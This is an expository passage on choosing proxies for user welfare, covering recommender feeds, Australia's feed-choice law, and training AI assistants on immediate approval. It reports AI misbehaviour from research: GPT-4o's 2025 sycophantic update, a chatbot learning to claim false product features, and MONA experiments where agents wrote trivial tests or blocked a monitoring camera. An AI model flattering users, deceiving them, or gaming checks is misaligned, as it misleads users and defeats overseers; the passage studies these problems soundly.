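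Shopping gives better evidence of what people value because they have to pay. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings made shoppers substantially better off than a single list of bestsellers did, though some gained much more than others. A person who spends $400 on a sofa has weighed it against other uses of the money, but she decides before she has lived with it. A recommender would count a visit to a popular restaurant as a success even if, as in Uğurel and Yabe's example, the person sat in traffic driving across town and wished she had gone to the café nearby.

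What people say they want can mislead too. Someone asked about her viewing may name a documentary she feels she ought to like, and a platform that relied on her answer would recommend things she never watches. Surveys also reach only people willing to answer them, and even those people might give a platform a few answers a year compared with thousands of clicks. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) describes Instagram's Your Algorithm tool, which lets people say which topics they want more or less of. But a request for "more cooking" doesn't specify whether the person wants one recipe or a whole evening of them.

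There is also a moral objection to treating users' reflective selves as their real selves and ranking content accordingly. A company that does this overrides what adults do in favour of what it thinks they should want. A nurse may knowingly choose to watch silly videos for an hour after a hard day, and replacing them with lectures would insult her.

This objection has less force where people have asked for help. Allcott and his co-authors let people set their own limits, and a ranking that follows someone's stated wishes hardly imposes anything on her. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in his contribution to the Harvard piece, says he likes recommendation algorithms and is grateful when one finds him a book on constitutional law. He objects to manipulation, which he defines as influence that fails to respect a person's capacity for reflective choice, for instance by exploiting her focus on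 the short term. On that definition, a ranking that finds and exploits Nadia's weak moments already interferes with her choices, so leaving it alone isn't neutral.

### Instagram's chronological feed

In September 2026, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told journalists in Australia that engagement and satisfaction both fall when people lose the ranked feed. The Australian government had just proposed a law that would let people turn off personalised recommendations. If satisfaction does fall, that is better evidence for ranking than any figure for time spent.

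Infobae's *Director de Instagram afirma que los usuarios “acabarán saturados de contenido”* (2026) reports that Mosseri said engagement can drop by as much as 50 per cent with a chronological feed, though he gave no exact figures. He also said that scores fall steeply on two Instagram surveys. One asks people every day how satisfied they are with the app, and the other asks whether particular posts were worth their time. In *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, Constantin (2026) objects that he was only arguing that a chronological feed reduces engagement, which is what the government wants. Her article also reports his claim about satisfaction, but her objection does not address it.

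His reason was that a chronological feed gives the most exposure to whoever posts most, and companies can post more than friends do. Suppose someone follows 100 friends who each post once a week and 10 brands that each post five times a day. Her friends produce about 14 posts a day and the brands produce 50, so nearly four in five posts come from brands. Constantin replies that Instagram's ranking taught companies to post so much. That may be true, but the brands would not stop just because the ranking was removed.

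The evidence is hard to assess without knowing how far satisfaction fell, for how long, and whether Instagram assigned people to the chronological feed at random. In the 2020 trial, time on Instagram fell by only about a tenth, although "engagement" may have meant likes and comments as well as time. Milli and colleagues found that people slightly preferred ranked tweets, which at least agrees with the direction of Mosseri's claim, though they studied another service and the gap was far smaller. Satisfaction might also fall at first and recover as people unfollow the brands that fill their feeds.

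Even if Mosseri is right about the average user, it doesn't follow that people shouldn't have the option of a chronological feed. He supposed that the few who really want one are happy with it, and it can suit them even if most people would be disappointed to have it imposed on them. He worried that if a whole community switched, brands would post even more and everyone else would reach fewer people. That is the reverse of a product trap, because each person's choice is reasonable but the combined result is worse for everyone. It would be a serious problem if most people opted out.

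Instagram already has a chronological feed of followed accounts, but Mosseri guessed that only a low single-digit percentage of Australians use it, mostly because people don't know about it. In Australia the ranked feed also comes back every time someone closes and reopens the app, which doesn't happen in the Netherlands. The low figure is therefore poor evidence of what users prefer, because it also depends on how easy Instagram makes the chronological feed to find and keep. According to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на Инстаграм*, Mosseri conceded more generally that ranking ends up giving too much weight to what Instagram can measure and too little to what it can't.

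### Australia's opt-out law

Australia passed its Digital Duty of Care law on 25 November 2026, and it takes effect a year later. According to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026), platforms will have to send new and existing users a notification offering a choice of default feed. One option contains only the accounts they follow, and the other includes recommendations. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, reported that when the government released the draft, it called the rule neither opt-in nor opt-out because users would have to choose one of the two feeds. The communications minister, Anika Wells, said in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* that platforms must also respect the choice, which would presumably end the automatic return to the ranked feed.

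The Senate passed the bill by 36 votes to 23 (Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*). Companies that break the law face fines of up to 5 per cent of global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is greater. Much of the criticism concerned other parts of the bill, which deal with harmful content. The conservative opposition said the bill gave the government too much power over speech, and the American ambassador warned that it would push platforms to censor lawful posts (The Standard's *Australia parliament backs law imposing massive new fines for big tech*).

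The feed rule avoids most of the paternalism objection because it bans nothing and leaves the decision to the user. She makes that decision in response to a notification rather than halfway through a run of videos, so her reflective self has a better chance of making it. But the notification's wording and design could still steer her, and platforms have plenty of experience designing notifications.

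The choice is also crude. One expert quoted by Scimex points out that many people might want a few recommendations among posts from accounts they follow, which an all-or-nothing switch doesn't allow. Nadia's best setting was also between the extremes, with some moreishness.

Once the law is in force, platforms will be able to compare people who choose each feed, but this won't show which feed is better for them, because those who opt out will probably be the ones who were unhappiest with the ranking. A platform could learn more by randomly varying which option the notification lists first. If the order changed some people's choices, the platform could compare the two groups' satisfaction months later and estimate how the choice of feed affected the people swayed by the order.

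Letting each user choose a feed does not help someone caught in a product trap. A student who wishes nobody at her university used Instagram can choose a calmer feed, but her friends will still make their plans there.

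## AI assistants trained on immediate approval

The developer of a chatbot can ask people what they think of it, whereas the operator of a video app has to guess from how people use the app. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for its replies, and OpenAI sometimes shows people two replies and asks which they prefer. These answers are stated preferences, so they avoid some of the problems with engagement. But people answer moments after reading the reply, when someone who asked for advice usually hasn't acted on it yet.

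### How ratings become a training signal

Developers typically ask people to pick the better of two replies to the same question, then use their choices to train a reward model that scores replies. In the usual formula, the chance that someone prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Developers then train the language model using these scores as the reward.

Training on immediate approval can turn a slight preference into a near-constant habit. Suppose people prefer a flattering reply to an equally informative plain one 60 per cent of the time. The reward model scores the flattering reply about 0.41 higher. If the usual penalty for moving away from the original model has strength β, full optimisation multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in scores. With β at 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold. A model that used to flatter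 half the time would now do it 98 per cent of the time, even though people preferred the plain reply 40 per cent of the time.

Flattery matters more when the user can't quickly check the answer. Suppose Helen asks an assistant whether to send her boss an angry letter of resignation. It could say she deserves better and offer to polish the letter, or it could say she should find a new job first. She may well prefer the first reply tonight, but she won't know for months which advice was better. Her rating is a fast signal for the quality of the advice. If she had asked how many grams are in an ounce, she could have checked the answer immediately.

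### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It was noticeably more prone to excessive agreement and flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

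The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward it.

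Adding a new reward can suddenly change which reply training favours. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than a plain one on the main reward but 0.4 higher on users' ratings. The flattering reply scores higher overall once the ratings have more than half the weight of the main reward. OpenAI published no figures of this kind, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the ratings.

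The model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. The A/B test measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage, so if flattery won people's approval during training, it would have won their approval in this test too.

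In its first public explanation, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. That is only part of the explanation, because the problem could be detected without following users for months. The expert testers had noticed something wrong before launch, and OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of the full release. A direct test for flattery would also have given a fast signal, and a much better one than short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to add such tests and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good.

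### Experiments with flattering assistants

Controlled experiments provide better evidence of what flattery does to people than the GPT-4o case, because OpenAI published no measure of how users fared. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 language models on requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. This figure counts only replies that took a clear position. On general requests for advice, the typical model took one in fewer than a third of its replies.

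They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing posts whose writers had been judged by readers to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that the models had to choose between two verdicts. Random guessing would have favoured the writer about as often, so this result is better evidence of poor judgement than of flattery.

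The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit readers had blamed their side, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a dispute from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who got the flattering version with people who got the critical one.

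| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read flattery. They trusted the advice less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

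Participants also rated the flattering replies as 9 to 15 per cent better and said they were more likely to come back, by 13 per cent in the live chats. A developer who relied on either measure would therefore choose the flattering chatbot. The person waiting for an apology doesn't rate the replies, so her welfare doesn't affect the rating.

The effects of ordinary flattery could be smaller than those in the table. In the live chats, the critical chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as support. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. Nobody established who was at fault in the real disputes, so some people may have been right not to apologise. The "dependence" in the title is a stated willingness to use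 the chatbot again, which is weak evidence that anyone came to depend on it.

### Following an assistant's advice

To find out what people do with advice, researchers have to contact them again later. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, did this with 2,302 people in the UK. Most of the team worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Each participant talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the model's instructions varied between these groups. A ninth group talked about hobbies.

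Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. The model had also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5 per cent of them said they had followed those. More than 60 per cent followed advice even when the stakes were high. However, *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. People may be willing to act on serious advice without accepting everything they read.

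The advice had no detectable lasting effect on wellbeing compared with a chat about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into a single score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up the gap was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. The immediate measure made the advice look worse than it turned out to be, presumably because discussing a personal problem is less pleasant than discussing a hobby. A model trained to maximise people's mood at the end of a conversation might learn to steer them away from their problems.

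People who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more than those who didn't. But the difference in the hobby group was 0.17, so the gap may reflect the kind of person who acts on suggestions. Giving the model personal information raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent and slightly raised later wellbeing, though not above that of the hobby group.

Every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Three weeks is also too short to judge a change of career. The researchers found no sign of harm, but they had added a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies, which would otherwise have reached 22 participants. A single conversation is also a poor guide to the effects of asking for advice every night.

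### Weeks of chatbot use

Longer trials have found both benefits and possible harms. Cathy Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, and randomly varied whether they typed or spoke and what they talked about. People who used it more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end, and spent less time with other people. But participants decided how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more.

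Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In one of their studies, the benefit recurred over a week of daily use. A week is too short to show whether a companion that relieves someone's loneliness each evening also makes her less likely to phone a friend.

The clearest benefits come from a chatbot designed for treatment. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, which they had trained on therapy conversations written by experts, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen by about half among users with depression, much more than among similar people on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison because people in treatment often improve partly from attention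 and the expectation of getting better. But the trial measured symptoms rather than whether people liked the chatbot, and Therabot's developers had started from a view of what good help looks like.

### The case against short-sighted alignment

Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) argue that current alignment methods wrongly treat what people prefer in the moment as a reliable guide to what will benefit them later. They call this "alignment myopia" and review its possible effects on thinking, relationships, emotions and people's sense of control over their own lives.

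Learning is perhaps their strongest example. A student who gets a finished essay from a chatbot has good reason to rate it highly, but she misses the practice of writing it. Denton and colleagues also cite a year-long study in which cancer specialists who used AI became more productive at first but gradually lost expertise. Specialists need that expertise to notice when the system is wrong.

Denton and colleagues concede that training signals are not the only cause of these harms. Some would occur even if a model never flattered anyone. For example, a doctor who stops reading scans herself will get worse at it even if the software gives her honest answers. Better training could help only if it made the software leave some of the work to her, which she might reasonably object to on a busy day.

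The paper reviews other people's research and contains no new experiments, and much of its evidence on relationships and society is tentative. It also lists benefits, such as greater confidence after rehearsing a difficult conversation with a chatbot. It makes a good case for measuring long-term effects, but doesn't establish how large those effects are or how much a different training signal would reduce them.

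Long-term effects on users are difficult to measure. People's lives change for many reasons besides the chatbot they use, and by the time a study has followed them for a year, the developer may have replaced the model. Denton and colleagues ask developers to state whose welfare they are trying to improve, over what period and by which values. They don't want developers to settle for long-term retention, which many recommender systems are built to increase, or to impose one idea of a good life.

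### Training on simulated hindsight

One remedy is to let people see what happened before they rate the advice. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and some of them could be harmful, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate them. Their method has four steps:

1. The chatbot advises a user.
2. The user, real or simulated, makes a decision.
3. A second model predicts the outcome of that decision.
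4. The rater sees the outcome and then judges the advice.

The method depends on keeping the prediction separate from the conversation. Ordinarily, the rater has to imagine how things will turn out, and a chatbot can improve its score by making her too optimistic. The second model doesn't see the chatbot's claims, so they can't influence its prediction of what a given choice will lead to. Exaggerating therefore doesn't improve the chatbot's score, even if the second model's predictions are sometimes wrong.

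Liang and colleagues tested this mainly on shopping advice. They scored a purchase as −1 if the product lacked a feature the shopper needed. If the product was suitable, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored zero. Suppose Omar needs a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has one for $1,000 and another for $1,250. The cheaper one scores 1 and the more expensive one 0.8. If the chatbot falsely claims that a 4K set has 8K resolution and he buys it, he scores −1, even though he may leave the conversation delighted.

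A large language model played the shoppers and raters during training. When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the value of purchases fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
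|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same immediate satisfaction ratings, with the worse one slightly ahead. Training on immediate ratings also made those ratings less informative. Satisfaction correlated significantly with the quality of users' decisions for the other chatbot, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings.

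These are large improvements, but the task was unusually easy to simulate. A television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, and the buyer finds out in one step. Predicting what will happen to Helen if she resigns would require a model of her boss, her savings and the job market. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex situations will need more elaborate simulations. The participants were also shopping for imaginary products, and the replies they saw were prepared in advance. On a separate test of sycophancy, hindsight training reduced the score only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667.

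### Leaving foresight to the overseer

Hindsight training makes the signal cover more of an action's later consequences. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *MONA*, worry about what a capable system might do to bring about a future that scores well. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later, so a system can learn to set up a trick several steps in advance. In their alternative, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, later rewards never count towards earlier actions. The system chooses each action to maximise its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is her judgement of whether the action will turn out well.

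Suppose a program first writes tests for a piece of software, then writes the software, and earns a reward for passing the tests. It would pass trivial tests every time and thorough ones 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training favours trivial tests, because they earn more reward at the second step. With training on immediate approval, an overseer might give thorough tests a score of 0.9 and trivial ones 0.2. The program then learns to write thorough tests, because the reward for passing them doesn't affect how it is trained at the first step.

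Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment much like this with a language model. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy, and their method, myopic optimisation, prevented this. In another experiment, a program moved boxes around a small grid while a camera checked that it put only one into a hole. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with a box and then put in more than one. With myopic optimisation, it put in only one, as intended. The experiments were small, and software stood in for the human overseer.

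The method performs worse when the system could have found a good plan that its overseer doesn't understand. It also depends on her approving actions based on what she expects them to lead to. If she waits for the results and approves whatever worked, she again rewards successful tricks.

The method also does not prevent cheating that is rewarded in a single step, which includes most flattery. If the approval came from Helen's thumbs-up, a chatbot trained this way would still learn to praise her letter. Reliant users give higher ratings, and the method could stop the chatbot from learning to make Helen more reliant over several weeks to get those ratings. To prevent both problems, a developer could ask an overseer to judge each reply and let the overseer consult a simulation first. The overseer would still have to decide whether it is good for Helen to resign, while knowing much less about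 Helen's job than Helen does.

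## What makes a good proxy

An overseer's judgement of Helen's letter and a simulation of what happens after she sends it are both still proxies. Anyone who replaces one proxy with another needs a way to tell whether the new one is better. The usual evidence is that the proxy and the goal have risen and fallen together in the past, but a proxy with that record can still lead people to do serious harm.

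### The surrogacy condition

Suppose a trial gives a drug to some patients, chosen at random. Let T be 1 for patients who take the drug and 0 for the others, let S be an early measure such as a blood test, and let Y be the later outcome that matters. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when researchers could judge the drug by S alone. His main condition is that once they know a patient's S, learning whether she took the drug tells them nothing more about her Y:

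P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

A weaker version, often enough for estimating average effects, applies the same rule to averages: E[Y | S, T] = E[Y | S].

The condition can fail when the drug also affects the outcome by another route. Suppose the drug raises S by 1, and each unit of S raises Y by 1, but the drug also lowers Y directly by 1.5. The total effect on Y is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Patients who take the drug get better test results but end up worse off. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

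The correlation between S and Y does not reveal this problem. If half the patients take the drug and S otherwise varies between patients with a standard deviation of 3, the correlation across the whole trial is 0.97, because nearly all the variation comes from differences between patients that are unrelated to the drug.

Even when the drug works only through S, the condition can fail. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives an example where unmeasured general health, U, adds to both the test result and the outcome: S = T + U and Y = S + U. The drug raises Y by exactly 1. But if two patients both have an S of 5, the one on the drug has a U of 4 and a Y of 9, while the other has a U of 5 and a Y of 10. If health varies a lot between patients, Y rises by nearly 2 for each unit of S in the trial's records, so a researcher who relied on that pattern would estimate the drug's effect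 at almost twice its real size.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them, hoping to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs did prevent deaths.

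The researchers first checked whether a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats. If it did, they randomly assigned the patient to keep taking it or to take a placebo, so the drugs had already succeeded by the proxy in everyone they compared. Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results for encainide and flecainide in 1991, after an average follow-up of ten months.

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
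| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients who took a drug, a harm the trial revealed because it counted deaths. The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats but made fatal rhythm disturbances more likely. The link between extra beats and death was real among untreated patients, so more data about them would only have made doctors more confident in the proxy.

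Some medical proxies, such as blood pressure, have a much better record. Several kinds of drug lower blood pressure in different ways, and many of them also reduce strokes. This is stronger evidence for the proxy than correlation among untreated people, because the other drugs are unlikely to all share one drug's harmful side effect.

### Distortion

The economist George Baker studied a similar problem in pay. An employer who can't measure what a worker contributes may base her pay on another measure, and she will do whatever raises that measure. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Contracts* (2002), Baker measures distortion by the angle between two directions: the mix of actions that raises the proxy fastest and the mix that raises the goal fastest.

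Suppose a tutoring company pays its developers by the number of lessons students complete. An hour spent trimming waste from the program adds 3 units to lessons completed and 1 to learning. An hour spent improving the practice questions adds 1 to lessons completed and 3 to learning. The direction of the proxy, lessons completed, is (3, 1), and the direction of the goal, learning, is (1, 3). The cosine of the angle between them is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3)/(√10 × √10) = 0.6, so the angle is about 53 degrees.

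In a simple version of Baker's model, where effort gets steadily more tiring and nobody minds risk, the best bonus achieves a share of the potential gain equal to the square of the cosine of the angle, which here is 36 per cent. If better practice questions instead reduced lessons by 1, the angle would be 90 degrees and no bonus for lessons would be worth paying. If they reduced lessons by 2, any bonus would do harm.

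The correlation between lessons finished and learning can be high in all three cases. Pupils finish more lessons and learn more on days when they are alert, whatever the developers have done. If alertness varies a lot, the two will be correlated in the records even at an angle of more than 90 degrees. The correlation therefore doesn't show how each responds to things the developers can change, which is what matters to the company.

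To estimate the angle, the company could change one thing at a time in small experiments and measure the effect on both lessons and learning. The estimate would hold only for the current program, because the angle will widen once the developers have removed all the waste.

### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan require a proxy to correlate with the goal across the situations and actions that a reference policy produces. The reference policy is how the system behaves before anyone optimises it for the proxy. They call it reward hacking if optimising such a proxy gives a worse result on the goal than the reference policy did.

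The correlation gives little information about situations that the reference policy rarely produces, so they penalise the system for moving into those situations. They measure departure from the reference policy with the chi-squared divergence, which squares the change in how often each situation occurs, divides by how often it used to occur, and sums the results. The same change therefore adds a larger penalty when the situation used to be rare. A rise from 1 per cent of the time to 20 per cent adds 0.19²/0.01, or 3.61, while a rise from 40 per cent to 59 per cent adds only 0.09.

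They also prove a lower bound on the gain in the goal. If r is the correlation between the proxy and the goal, g is the gain in the proxy and D is the square root of the divergence, the goal gains at least (g − D√(1 − r²))/r. Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the goal rises by at least 0.5 if D is 1. If D is 2, the bound is −0.25, so the goal might have fallen.

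In experiments that included simulated traffic, a simulated pandemic and language models, this penalty generally worked better than the usual one, which compares the system's actions but ignores the situations they lead to. But like early stopping, this penalty keeps the system close to where it started. A school whose program teaches almost nothing would want a large change, and the penalty would discourage a good change as much as a bad one.

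### Combining early measures

A treatment can easily affect the long-term outcome in ways that a single early measure misses, but ten measures together are less likely to miss them. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang therefore combine several measures into a "surrogate index". Researchers use older records that contain both the early measures and the long-term outcome to fit a model that predicts the outcome from the measures. They then use its predictions to compare the two groups in a new experiment, as Netflix did with its 14-day figures.

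Athey and her co-authors tested the index on a job-training programme in California whose participants had been followed for nine years. Using employment figures from the first year and a half, the index gave an estimate close to the programme's average effect on employment over the nine years. The standard error was 35 per cent smaller than with the nine-year data, because the index leaves out much of the random variation in people's later lives.

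*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method needs two main assumptions. One is surrogacy, with the whole set of early measures in place of S. The other is comparability, which means the early measures must predict the outcome in the new experiment as they did in the older records. A model fitted before a recession might fail afterwards even if the training programme affected people only through early employment.

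Both assumptions are doubtful for online services. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent change to a product keeps affecting people after the early measurements end. A new ranking influences what someone sees on day 60 as well as on day 6, so its effect can't all come through behaviour on day 6. The workshop's participants also found that elaborate indices are often no better for making decisions than the short-run version of the outcome, and are much harder to explain.

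Adding measures helps only if they capture effects that the others miss. Chen simulated an advertising experiment in which some of the effect on purchases bypassed website visits, then added a second early measure. When the second measure carried all of the effect that bypassed visits, the index's 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true effect 96 per cent of the time. When it carried half, the intervals contained the true effect only 80 per cent of the time.

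Hartog and colleagues propose predicting an experiment's long-term effects from past experiments instead of past users. Their method finds the past experiments whose early effects were most similar to the new one's, and uses their later effects to make the prediction. They developed it with 196 experiments from the delivery company DoorDash, using results from the first 20 days to predict the effect on day 55. The method doesn't require surrogacy for individual users, but it does require the company to have run many long experiments, including some that resemble the new one.

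### Failures that are hard to detect

Chen shows that a company can go badly wrong if it uses a surrogate index and relies on a statistical test to detect when surrogacy fails. In his example, people join an experiment over four weeks, and each person's outcome takes another two weeks to observe. After two and a half weeks, the company has early measures for everyone who has joined so far but final outcomes for only a fifth of them. If surrogacy holds, the index already gives an estimate as precise as the company would get by waiting until week six and using the outcomes alone.

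A safer method, PPI++, uses the known outcomes to correct the predictions. Suppose a change raises purchases by 0.50 percentage points among customers whose outcomes are known, and the model predicts a rise of 0.38 for those customers and 0.36 for everyone. The prediction for everyone is 0.02 lower, so the method subtracts some multiple of 0.02 from 0.50. If the multiple is 1, the estimate is 0.48. In Chen's simulation, PPI++ reached the same precision about half a week earlier than the known outcomes alone, which saves much less time than the index does.

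If surrogacy holds, the two methods should give similar estimates, so a large gap between them suggests that it may not hold. Chen's diagnostic tests whether the gap is too large to be chance. In a simulation with 10,000 people where a fifth of the effect bypassed the proxy, the index's 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect only 68 per cent of the time, and the diagnostic gave a warning in only 14 per cent of runs.

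Chen calls this the detection-damage gap. With 10,000 people, the gap covers cases where between 9 and 37 per cent of the effect bypasses the proxy. In that range, the intervals contain the true value less than 90 per cent of the time, but the diagnostic misses the problem more than half the time. With 100,000 people, the range is 3 to 16 per cent. A larger sample makes the diagnostic more sensitive, but it also narrows the intervals around a wrong estimate, so smaller violations become harmful.

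Chen also tested the methods on two real experiments by hiding most of the outcomes at random and checking whether each method could recover the result from the complete data. In the Hillstrom experiment, a retailer sent marketing emails to two thirds of 64,000 customers. The emails raised the share who visited the website from 10.6 to 16.7 per cent, and the share who bought something from 0.57 to 1.07 per cent. They also appeared to make visitors more likely to buy, since 6.4 per cent of visitors who got an email bought something, compared with 5.4 per cent of visitors who did not get one.

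An index based on visits misses this last effect. It multiplies about 6.1 extra visits per 100 customers by the overall share of visitors who buy, roughly 6 per cent, and gets 0.37 extra purchases instead of the actual 0.50. Chen found that the index's estimate was 25 per cent too low and that its intervals contained the right value only 7 per cent of the time. The diagnostic gave a warning in 11 per cent of trials.

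The Criteo online advertising experiment had almost 14 million users. Advertising again seemed to make visitors more likely to buy (6.4 per cent bought with advertising, against 5.1 per cent without), and the index's estimate was 49 per cent too low. The diagnostic detected the problem every time when it used data from all the users, and smaller samples from the same experiment show how much data it needed.

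| Users in the sample | Index intervals that contained the right value | Samples with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 85% | 27% |
| 30,000 | 66% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 20% |
| 300,000 | 0% | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 56% |
| 3,000,000 | 0% | 100% |

PPI++ did much better, but its intervals contained the right value only 85 per cent of the time with 30,000 users. Purchases were so rare that the smaller group in a sample might include only a few. PPI++ can also fail when people who join early respond differently from people who join later. In a simulation where the effect grew over the enrolment period, it underestimated the effect by about a third.

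The index got the direction of the effect right in both real experiments, so a company using it only to decide whether to send the emails or run the advertisements would have chosen correctly. Chen then simulated sets of 200 experiments in which a company launched every change with a statistically significant gain. The company lost 40 per cent of the possible gains when it used the index and 74 per cent when it used PPI++, because PPI++ missed more small improvements. When a tenth of the experiments had effects that reversed, the loss with the index rose to 55 per cent, still below the 72 per cent with PPI++. But the company now launched about three harmful changes in every 200 experiments when it used the index, roughly nine times as many as with PPI++. These percentages are based on total gains, which offset a loss from one change with a gain from another, even if different people bear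 the loss.

### Scoring proxies on past experiments

Companies with many past experiments often rank possible proxies by how closely effects on the proxy have tracked effects on the goal. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) scores a proxy on three things. It gives 60 per cent of the weight to correlation across experiments, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and 20 per cent to how often the proxy and the goal moved in the same direction. The remaining 20 per cent depends on how rarely the proxy pointed the wrong way within a group of users, such as the most active fifth. This last part is useful because a change can harm one group even when the average improves.

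The tests of the score are weak. Early engagement scored 0.80 on the Criteo data and 0.62 on data from a video app, and led to the right decision in 98 per cent of simulated experiments on average. But in all 50 of the Criteo experiments the right decision was to launch, so always launching would have been right every time. One proxy with a slightly negative correlation was also right every time. The 50 experiments were random slices of one real trial, so the advertising had the same underlying effect in each, and any correlation across them must have come from chance differences between the groups of users. The score also picked the same best proxies as correlation alone.

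Chance differences are a problem in real archives of experiments too. Suppose the treatment group in one experiment happens to include more heavy shoppers. That group will click and spend more, even if the change being tested did nothing. Clicks and spending will then seem to move together across experiments, even when the changes affected neither. Several companies have developed methods to subtract this shared error.

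Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, finds that subtracting shared error can make the choice of proxy worse. In his example, true effects on proxy A have a covariance of 1.0 with true effects on the goal, and those on proxy B have a covariance of 0.8, so A is better. Shared error adds 1.0 to A's figure and 0.4 to B's, which makes them 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the error restores the correct values, but it also shrinks the gap between them from 0.8 to 0.2. The figures are just as noisy as before, so the company would need sixteen times as many experiments to be equally sure of picking A.

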